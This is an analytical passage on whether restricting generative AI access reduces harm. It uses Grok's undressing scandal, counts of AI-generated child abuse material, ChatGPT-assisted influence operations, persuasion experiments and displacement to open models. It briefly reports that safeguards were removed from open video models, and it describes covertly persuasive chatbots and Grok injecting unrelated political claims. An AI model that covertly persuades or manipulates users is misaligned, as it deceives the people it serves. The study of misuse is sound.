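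With an expiry date, a restriction would lapse unless the developer published evidence that it still prevents harm. One test is whether people can already download an equally capable model without the safeguard. If they can, the restriction mostly burdens honest users, and the developer should usually drop it. That test would be a mistake for sexual images of real people, because each developer could justify dropping its consent check by pointing to other developers' models.

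## How much harm the generated content does and how few people cause it

To show that a restriction still prevents harm, a developer needs estimates of two quantities in the opening section's test, h (the damage each malicious user does) and p (the share of users who are malicious). The evidence on h is much better than the evidence on p, though the evidence on h varies widely by kind of content.

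### Grok at the turn of the year

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users of X then began asking the chatbot to undress other people. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

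The reporters ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models. One picked out images of women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up, that is about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

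With a sample of 20,000, chance alone would shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate depends far more on what CCDH counted as sexualized. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as sexual poses and situations, and did not look at what users had asked for. The three million therefore includes photographs of women edited without their consent, but also pictures of women who do not exist and of users who, like Musk, wanted to see themselves in a bikini.

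CCDH used an AI tool to sort the images, which adds another uncertainty. Fontana's team at Delft, which studied Grok later in the winter, used a model to flag conversations in which Grok had fulfilled requests for intimate images of real people. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but when a person reviewed all of them, the team could confirm only 1,526 (58%). The model's task was harder than that of CCDH's tool, so the same correction does not apply to CCDH's count, but a count that relies mainly on a classifier may well be too high.

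The figure for children is the least certain. It is based on only 101 images, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, and small mistakes have a large effect when the category is so rare. Wrongly classing one in 200 of the sampled images as a sexualised child would produce 100 cases by itself. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 2% of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share, but it includes 18-year-olds and pictures with nothing sexual in them. AI Forensics' findings on adults are closer to CCDH's, with people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images.

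None of the three counts directly measures non-consensual intimate imagery, but the totals are so large that even a small fraction would amount to a great deal of it. If only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million pictures showed a real woman who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger's team. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than an edited photograph and may do more damage.

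The number of images is also a poor measure of how much people suffer. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, who described immediate distress, isolation and a rupture in their social lives. Someone might feel this after her colleagues see a single picture, while one more fake of a pop star who already appears in dozens may add little harm. About 81% of the people depicted in the confirmed Delft cases looked like women or girls. The researchers' model classed 23% of those depicted as private individuals, 24% as celebrities and 25% as online content creators, but it assigned the right public role only 52% of the time, so this split is unreliable. Fontana and colleagues think the true share of private individuals is probably higher.

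X was slow to remove even the worst images. On 15 January, a week after CCDH's sampling period ended, 29% of the sexualised images of children it had found were still up on X. Others could still be opened by anyone with the image file's URL after the post was gone.

### Child abuse material and where analysts look

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation assess material that they find or that the public reports, rather than a sample, and decide whether it is criminal under British law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos for 2025. The charity's best-known figure is for videos alone, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

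That is a more than 260-fold increase, but other measures in the same data grew much less. Reports containing realistic AI material rose about two and a half times, from 193 to 491. The charity assessed 15,036 items over the two years, which implies about 7,000 for 2024 and total growth of roughly 15%. If videos went from almost none to 3,443, then still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

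The charity's analysts suggest that videos increased because several open video models came out in 2025 and people who had been making still images switched to video. This is their impression, and the charity doesn't record such switches. If they are right, the rise partly reflects the same offenders making more severe material. Of the AI videos assessed over the two years, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 33% of the AI images.

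All these numbers also depend on where people look, and the charity acknowledges that its video total reflects where its analysts search and what the public reports. An analyst who finds one busy forum can add hundreds of items in a week, while material that offenders exchange privately may never be counted. The figures are therefore a minimum. Realistic abuse videos exist in the thousands, but we can't tell from these counts what fraction of the total has been found.

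### What was in the 1.5 million reports

A much larger number comes from the United States. American technology companies report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse that passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold rise in the last year does not necessarily mean that the number of AI-made abuse images grew as much.

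NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks the last figure into categories that change how it should be interpreted. The categories below add up to slightly less than 1.5 million because NCMEC rounds them.

| What the 2025 reports were about | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon's AI services, with no information police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users who put an abuse file into an AI tool or altered one, with no text prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
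| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | over 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Amazon's 1.1 million reports came from scanning pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train its models, not from catching people making abuse images. It automatically reported everything that its software matched to known CSAM. Such software reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a database of fingerprints from confirmed abuse images. Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything.

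Amazon says that it later had people review the 1,098,047 files, and that they found 4,376 were CSAM and the other 99.60% were false positives. The company retracted those 1,093,671 reports, so nearly three quarters of the year's AI-linked total concerned pictures that were not abuse material of any kind.

In January 2026, before Amazon had published that count, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn traced the misunderstanding to a single box labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). A company might tick it because a user had generated an abuse image, because a user had typed a request for one, or because an old photograph of a real child had turned up in training data. In July 2025 NCMEC disclosed 485,000 reports with the box ticked for the first half of the year. The New York Times interpreted them as a surge in AI-made material, and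 the press release for a Senate bill on AI and CSAM cited the article. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, which told Bloomberg that none of them involved AI-generated material.

Reports from sources other than Amazon also grew. Without Amazon's reports, the categories in the table still come to about 330,000. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were part of that year's 67,000, reports from other sources rose from about 36,000 to 330,000. Part of this ninefold rise may come from companies that have started to look. A report of an attempt can also mean that a filter worked, since a developer often learns of an attempt by blocking it.

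The reports also err in the other direction, because companies leave most AI-generated material unlabelled. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had labelled just over 11,000, less than a tenth as many.

In 2024 and 2025, NCMEC learned of more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This is the smallest number on NCMEC's page but the most informative about harm, because it counts known children rather than reports, files or matches. It is again a minimum, since police identify only some victims.

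### Propaganda that someone noticed

OpenAI bans accounts that run influence operations and publishes case studies of the operations. The case studies cover only those the company caught on its own service, so they can't show how common such operations are. They are much better evidence of what propagandists want from a language model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write short social media posts advertising the site, and did not use it for the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, sometimes under the wrong name. One paper on migration was attributed to an Australian professor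 of food science.

The operation's social media posts generally got few views, but Telegram channels linked to it had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI uses the six-category Breakout Scale to measure how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It placed this one at the low end of Category Three, meaning that the operation used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. The company's first report on such operations, in 2024, rated none above Category Two, according to The Record.

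Two cases that OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, went further. In one, a Russian group worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The group's members used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After the Polish press reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who openly support Bandera from entering Poland.

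This is the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has come across. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives its rating as Category Five, the first at that level. But the reach shouldn't be credited to AI. Impersonating an office in a fake email is an old trick, and it worked because teachers believed the sender. The group also ran a fake research centre, where most of the published work came from local employees who apparently didn't know their employer was Russian. Forgeries, such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, made up a minority of what the operators asked ChatGPT for, though a few spread widely enough to draw official denials. The operators also took credit in reports to their superiors for events they had nothing to do with, so their own accounts of their influence are unreliable.

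The other October case is better evidence that a language model can help an influence operation. Operators in Iran invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but hardly anyone reacted to them.

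Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such publishable English a few years ago. AI helped by improving the quality of the writing. The operation's hundred articles between July 2025 and October 2026 come to about seven a month, which any limit on the number of outputs would allow. Such a limit would reduce the mass-produced comments, but those achieved next to nothing. This fits the argument that building an audience is harder than producing a post, since the Iranians relied on editors to reach existing readers.

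### A quarter of an hour with a persuasive machine

People who see propaganda may ignore it, so its reach alone doesn't show how much influence it has. Two large experiments from 2026 tested how well AI changes minds, and their results were very different but compatible. One found that AI is more persuasive than the best human persuaders, and the other found that it has almost no effect.

Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes and answered again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

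AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did, while ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes, moved it by 8.3 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

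The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost nearly a third of its effect and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. More factual claims went with more persuasion, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

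In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, raised it by 7 pence. This is probably the closest experimental evidence on fraud, because a scammer also has to persuade a stranger to hand over money. But the charity was genuine, and nobody could lose more than a pound.

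Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people whose political views they had tried to change, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

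The experiment's participants had also agreed to talk about politics for 15 minutes, which a propagandist can rarely get strangers to do. Suppose a propagandist's chatbot messages a million people and 1% of them stay for such a conversation. Those 10,000 people would move by 13 points, but the average across the million would be 0.13 points, and about 0.02 a few months later. The 1% is invented and may be too high.

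Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to a persuasive conversation. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

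The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

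The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers had picked a subject that touches on work and money and had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. 40% of the group never encountered an argument about it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate for those who did encounter an argument was still only 0.068. A remark of about 50 words in a chat about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument.

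People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably be more persuasive but lose more customers. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed immediately.

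Velez and colleagues list reasons the effect could be smaller or larger outside their study. Few Americans have firm views on the subject they tested, so opinions might move even less in an election. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. A 1-point shift could also decide a close election.

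In the American experiment, the persuader is whoever runs the chatbot, so limiting what customers can do with the model offers no protection. Velez and colleagues suggest outside audits that compare a chatbot's answers over time, since covert persuasion has to show up in what it writes. Access controls are relevant to the situation that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, in which someone uses a persuasive model to influence strangers. Limiting the length and speed of replies would make the model less persuasive, but would also inconvenience everyone who wants a long answer quickly.

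### The nine busiest accounts

The case for restricting access starts from the claim that a few users cause most of the harm. Fontana and colleagues tested this only for intimate images generated by Grok. They collected public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had tightened its rules, and found 19,998 users who had asked for an image. Of these, 839 had obtained at least one intimate image that the researchers confirmed.

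| Users with confirmed cases | Number of users | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active | 9 | 309 | 20% |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 | 548 | 36% |
| One case only | 669 | 669 | 44% |

Misuse in this data is concentrated among a few people, but less than the claim suggests. Nine people out of almost 20,000 produced a fifth of the cases, averaging 34 each. People who appear in the data only once produced the largest share.

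If X had permanently banned every user after their first confirmed case, and nobody had come back under another name, the 170 repeat requesters would have produced 170 cases instead of 857. By this rough estimate, bans would have prevented 687 cases, or 45% of the total. The other 839 would still have happened, because each was a user's first. Only a measure that acts before the image is generated, such as a check on sexual edits of real people, could prevent those.

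The share of malicious users is also far higher than in the earlier example, at 4.2%, or about one in 24, rather than one in 100,000. If a restriction on image editing prevents half the harm and costs each lawful user ten cents, it meets the test once each offender does about $4.60 of harm. At a cost of one dollar per lawful user, the threshold would be about $46. The share is so high because it counts only people who publicly asked Grok for an image, not everyone who uses a chatbot. A narrow restriction on a feature that many people abuse is much easier to justify than a general restriction on a product that few people abuse.

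Fontana's sample probably understates how concentrated the misuse is. The researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations, so a person who had made ten fakes could easily appear only once, and someone with three accounts would count as three people. The sample's timing may instead make misuse look more concentrated, because casual users were more likely than persistent ones to have given up after X tightened the rules. Private requests, which the team could not see, may follow a different pattern.

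The surge at the turn of the year suggests that many of the misusers were opportunistic. Grok's output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post, probably because many people who would never have looked for a nudify app saw others misusing Grok and joined in. It's unlikely that so many committed abusers appeared that quickly. Without a count of users for those nine days, this remains an inference.

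Influence operations differ because a few people pretend to be many. A single office can run seven fake journalists, and OpenAI thought that the Iranian operation looked like a firm working for hire. Some of these groups also return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company exposed in October 2024 and found using its models again a year later, along with other companies' video tools. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes only five accounts, whose output appeared on the websites and social media accounts of two operations that the company disrupted the year before.

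Fraud, too, seems to involve a small team and many targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some prompts into ChatGPT themselves and used an automated chatbot for other work. The evidence on CSAM is mixed. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts see material from people with powerful hardware who use techniques that can take months to learn. But they also see companion sites that let visitors generate criminal images, and members of the public have found these sites through advertisements on ordinary social networks.

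Such cases show that small groups can do a lot of harm, but not what share of the total harm they do. Often they don't even show how large the groups are. OpenAI's August report, for example, mentions "a cluster" of Russian accounts without giving a number. NCMEC's totals count reports, and one offender may account for one report or for fifty. Outsiders could study Grok because its replies to users on X are public. For private chatbots and image generators, only the developer can connect requests to accounts. To test whether a few people cause most of the harm, the developer would have to publish, for each kind of content, how many accounts it banned, what share of the violations came from the busiest 1% of them, and how many of the people behind them it later caught again. If a handful of accounts were responsible for nearly all the fraud, for instance, investigating those accounts would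 do more good than a filter applied to every customer.

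## Whether restrictions stop the people they are aimed at

In the test from the opening section, s is the share of harm that a restriction prevents. Its value depends on whether the people it blocks give up, find a way past it, or switch to a substitute. In January 2026, X restricted Grok twice in one week, which created a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can learn from.

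### Grok before and after

At first, anyone on X could make and edit pictures with Grok for free, up to a daily limit. On 9 January, Grok began telling users they needed a paid subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026). On 14 January, X said it had also taken technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Euronews, 2026).

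AI Forensics sampled Grok's images over the New Year and again on 13 and 14 January. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10%. Conger and colleagues found that the total number of images also dropped significantly after the paywall, so the number showing people in minimal clothing probably fell by more than four fifths.

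This is the most useful comparison available because one organisation measured the same thing both times, but it does not show which restriction caused the fall. The second sample ended on the day X announced its block on undressing people, so most of the fall came before the announcement. The paywall alone does not explain the fall well. Verified users, who in practice pay X, made 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If paying users had carried on as before, excluding everyone else would have cut the number of images by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing would have dropped below 10% only if paying users' share had already been below 10%, which would put everyone else's at about 65%. A gap that wide is possible but unlikely, so X had probably started filtering requests before it said so.

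Other events in the same fortnight may have contributed to the fall. Musk warned on 3 January that people who made illegal content would face consequences, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and some users may have tired of the joke. X had no unrestricted version of Grok to compare with. Still, the fall was so large and quick that the restrictions very likely caused much of it.

It also seems to have lasted. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises an investigation by WIRED, in which researchers said that filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of deepfake forums had complained about the tighter moderation. Their complaints are informative because these users have a strong motive to get round the filters.

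The restrictions covered Grok's public account on X but not its separate app and website. Bloomberg notes that the app still made pictures without a subscription, and Conger's team found that people could still generate sexual content there in private. When AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok in mid-January, most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some was more explicit than anything the X account had posted. *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, carried by LexisNexis, reports a test by nine Reuters reporters after the new curbs. The public account no longer produced as many images, but the chatbot still sexualised pictures of people even when the reporters warned it that they did not consent.

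A blocked user could therefore find a substitute made by the same company, but had to open another program and then post the picture separately. X had thus restored one of the steps that Grok's public replies had removed. This probably helped most of the women whom strangers had been digitally undressing in replies to the women's own posts. It did much less for someone whose former partner wanted a picture to send to her employer.

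### What remained in February and March

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained after the restrictions. X had declined their request for official access to its data, so they had ten accounts open Grok's public replies at random times each day and save the latest conversations. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the team could still retrieve the images from 50,041.

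The 1,526 confirmed cases of intimate imagery are 3.05% of those 50,041 conversations. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented. On most days the share was in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, so no single burst explains the total.

In 86% of cases the user sexualised a single person. The people depicted included celebrities, content creators and private individuals, and about 5% were politicians. Musk was among the most frequent targets. But even the two most frequent named targets appeared in only 28 conversations each, so a list of protected celebrities would have prevented few of these cases.

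The 839 people behind these cases had presumably all paid for a subscription, since X had limited Grok's image tools to subscribers almost six weeks before the study began. Being traceable through their payment records evidently did not deter them, perhaps because few expected X to use those records against them.

X's announcement had named bikinis as an example of revealing clothing, but only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear. Another 60% involved some other way of exposing more of the body, or several ways at once. X's filter may have worked well on bikinis and less well on other requests that led to a similar picture, but without a matching count from January, this is a guess.

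This 3% is not comparable with the 65% that CCDH estimated for the turn of the year, so the two figures don't show that X eliminated 95% of the abuse. CCDH sampled images, and its count included invented people and willing users, as the previous section explained. Fontana's team sampled conversations and counted only confirmed requests for intimate pictures of real people.

How far the share fell depends on how many of CCDH's sexualised images met the stricter definition. If half did, the January figure is 32.5% and the share fell by about nine tenths. If only one in 20 did, the figure is 3.25% and the share hardly fell. Nobody has recounted the January images by the stricter definition, and Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell from their own data whether the problem grew or shrank.

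Even matching percentages would not show how many images were made. If Grok made a tenth as many images in March as in early January, an unchanged share of 3% would still mean 90% fewer pictures of victims. The AI Forensics samples avoid the problem of definitions, but they end on 14 January and measure clothing, not consent. Together the two studies support the modest conclusion that revealing pictures on X fell steeply within days, but paying users were still making intimate images of real people ten weeks later. NewsX reports that a later NBC News review found dozens of such images on X in a month, but that count includes only those that reporters came across.

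### Where blocked users can go

None of these studies followed the people whom X turned away. Research on other sites shows what was available to them.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people post a photograph and ask strangers to make a sexual image or video from it. The study covered 27 January to 8 March, when X's restrictions were already in force, and identified 24,105 such images and videos. A commercial detector estimated that one family of open-weights models had made 42% of the fully synthetic images and that a single open-weights video model had made two thirds of the videos. The researchers saw only a few cases of someone tricking a restricted general-purpose service into helping.

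The detector can be wrong, and Cui and colleagues left out pictures in which only the clothing was fake because it could not reliably identify their source. Still, it is clear enough that people on this board mostly used models that run on their own computers, so restricting Grok took away something they did not need.

Most people who asked for images could not have made them. They relied on a small group of skilled users who did the work for free, the busiest of whom produced 780 items, about 3% of the total. This complicates the distinction between opportunistic and sophisticated misusers, since someone with no skill can get much the same result as an expert by posting a photograph and waiting. A safeguard that only experts can remove therefore protects the public less than it seems to, because one expert can remove it for hundreds of people.

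The study also tests two measures that are supposed to work on open models. One is taking specialised models down. Of the sexual models that people shared on the board, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once, but anyone could still download them from an archive. The other is filtering sexual material out of the training data, which an earlier section described as the only control with a real chance of still working after a model is downloaded. The developers of the leading video model say they filtered out all inappropriate content, but other people later trained the model to produce it. Filtering may have delayed them or deterred people without the skill, but the model still reached the board.

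Substitutes differ in whom they hurt. About 56% of the items on the 4chan board showed people the researchers did not classify as celebrities, and they counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. Earlier studies put the figure at 4.7%, but the largest site they examined allowed only celebrities, so the comparison is unfair. The 4chan figure is also imprecise, because the software that identified celebrities was right 88% of the time in a test. Still, private individuals seem to be a much larger share of the victims there than in Fontana's sample from Grok.

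A person who moves from Grok to such a board may also do a different kind of damage. Cui and colleagues found that pictures of private individuals rarely left their original thread, so fewer acquaintances may see them than would see a reply under the victim's own post. But the pictures are often more explicit, a third of the items were videos, and victims cannot report pictures they never learn about. It would therefore be wrong to count every displaced user as either a complete failure of the restriction or a success.

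For someone who doesn't know such a board exists, the nearest substitute is a nudify service. X carried posts promoting these services. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes one that invited readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, from researching the wider problem. YouTube and X sent the 5.7 million users mentioned earlier to nudify apps between December and March, a period that includes the months when X was tightening restrictions on Grok.

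Search engines can also lead people to nudify apps. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the German think tank Agora Digital searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members had pages on what the researchers call gateway sites, which put a link to a nudify app next to the politician's biography or portrait. Someone who searches for a politician's name can come across such an app without looking for one. The researchers also found search results that still pointed to sites authorities had seized.

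### Three forums after an American vote

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later Mr. Deepfakes, the large forum for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two events as one shock and examines what happened on three other forums.

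The researchers used a method called synthetic control. For each forum section that hosts sexual fakes, they built a comparison from a weighted combination of the site's other pornographic sections, choosing the weights so that the comparison closely tracked the real section before the vote. Any difference between the two after the vote is the estimated effect. To check whether chance could explain such a difference, they repeated the exercise for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected. A real effect should stand out from the differences found in these tests.

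| Section | Average difference from its twin, posts per week | Did it stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more | Yes, first of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes, first of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Site B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 more | First of 10, which chance alone would produce one time in ten |

No section showed a significant fall. Site A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than its twin. The 4chan figure counts all posts on the requests board, but of 1,000 opening posts the researchers read from the period, 86% were requests for a sexual fake.

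Some of the extra activity presumably came from former users of Mr. Deepfakes switching sites, which wouldn't raise the total, but it would be hard to explain the whole increase that way. Mr. Deepfakes averaged roughly 134 posts a week over its seven years, about 49,000 in all, and Site A alone gained more than five times that weekly average. The comparison is rough, because posts on the two sites aren't equivalent and Mr. Deepfakes may have been busier than average at the end. Mr. Deepfakes had itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes section in 2018.

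The timing is the weakest part of the study. Activity on Site A began to rise six weeks before the vote, in mid-March, when a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, which disrupts the comparison just before the vote. Better image generators also appeared throughout the year and could have increased posting in the fakes sections but not in the others. The results are therefore good evidence against a large, quick fall in activity on these forums, but much weaker evidence that the vote caused an increase.

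They are also only indirect evidence about access controls, because the vote did not remove anyone's access to a generator. It raised the penalty people could expect for publishing, and the researchers saw no sign that the forums were removing material. The study is therefore at least as much evidence against relying on punishment as against restricting access. It covers people who already post on forums dedicated to sexual material, who are among the hardest to deter. Its data would not include people the law stopped from making a fake in the first place, such as a schoolboy who decided against it.

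A ban on the tools themselves would be a more direct test. The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect only this week (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*), so it has no results yet.

### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

The effect of substitutes can be put into numbers, at least in principle. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from the idea that withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar capability. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The calculation has three steps:

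1. By time t, a member of the group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt).
2. If the developer releases the model, everyone in the group has the capability immediately, so the probability becomes 1.
3. Release therefore adds only the difference, which is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to the group, the amount added is q × e^(−λt).

The same expression gives what the group loses at time t because the model is withheld. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates, sets q at 1 for everyone, and adds a three-year horizon for comparison.

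| Group | λ per year | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release after one year | Added by release after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | About 13 months | 39% | 6% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | About 17 months | 50% | 12% |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Indefinite | About 100% | About 100% |

With these rates, withholding a model for a year hurts defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop, because the adversaries find substitutes faster. It also keeps almost all of the capability from opportunists, so both supporters and opponents of restrictions can cite the table.

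Which side gains more from release can change with the assumptions. In one of Commey's own counterexamples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, release adds 82% of the capability to the adversaries and 22% to the defenders. If a capability is worth five times as much to adversaries as to defenders, release can also add more to the adversaries even when they find substitutes much faster.

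Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. The paper lists six quantities that still need measuring, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how much harm comes from people who could cause it only with an easy public release. Its evidence comes from cybersecurity. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weights models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is the delay between releases, not the time a particular hacker or hospital needs to find a model and get it working.

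Cybersecurity is also an imperfect comparison for harmful content because defenders don't always need the same capability as attackers. In cybersecurity they do, since a model that finds a weakness also helps someone repair it. Commey's main argument against withholding is the loss to defenders, which almost disappears for sexual fakes. A few people need such images to build detectors, but the woman in a fake nude picture can't protect herself by making more of them. The loss matters more for fraud and propaganda, where banks and social networks can use language models to spot suspicious messages.

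The constant rate is also unrealistic because it implies that people find substitutes independently, with the same chance every month. When a developer publishes a good image model, everyone can use it as a substitute from the same day. A restriction can therefore work well for a year and then suddenly lose most of its effect.

### When most misusers are opportunists

Commey's formula makes it possible to test a common inference, which Solaiman and colleagues drew as early as 2019: that restrictions work best where misusers have little skill or determination. If opportunists cause a share w of the harm and sophisticated misusers cause the rest, and if harm is proportional to access, the share of harm a restriction prevents at time t is

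s = w × e^(−λₒt) + (1 − w) × e^(−λₛt)

where λₒ is the rate for opportunists and λₛ the rate for sophisticated misusers. Suppose opportunists cause 90% of the harm. With Commey's rates, s is 94% after one year and 91% after three. If they cause only 10% of the harm, s is 45% after one year and 15% after three. The inference seems to hold, and the advantage grows with time.

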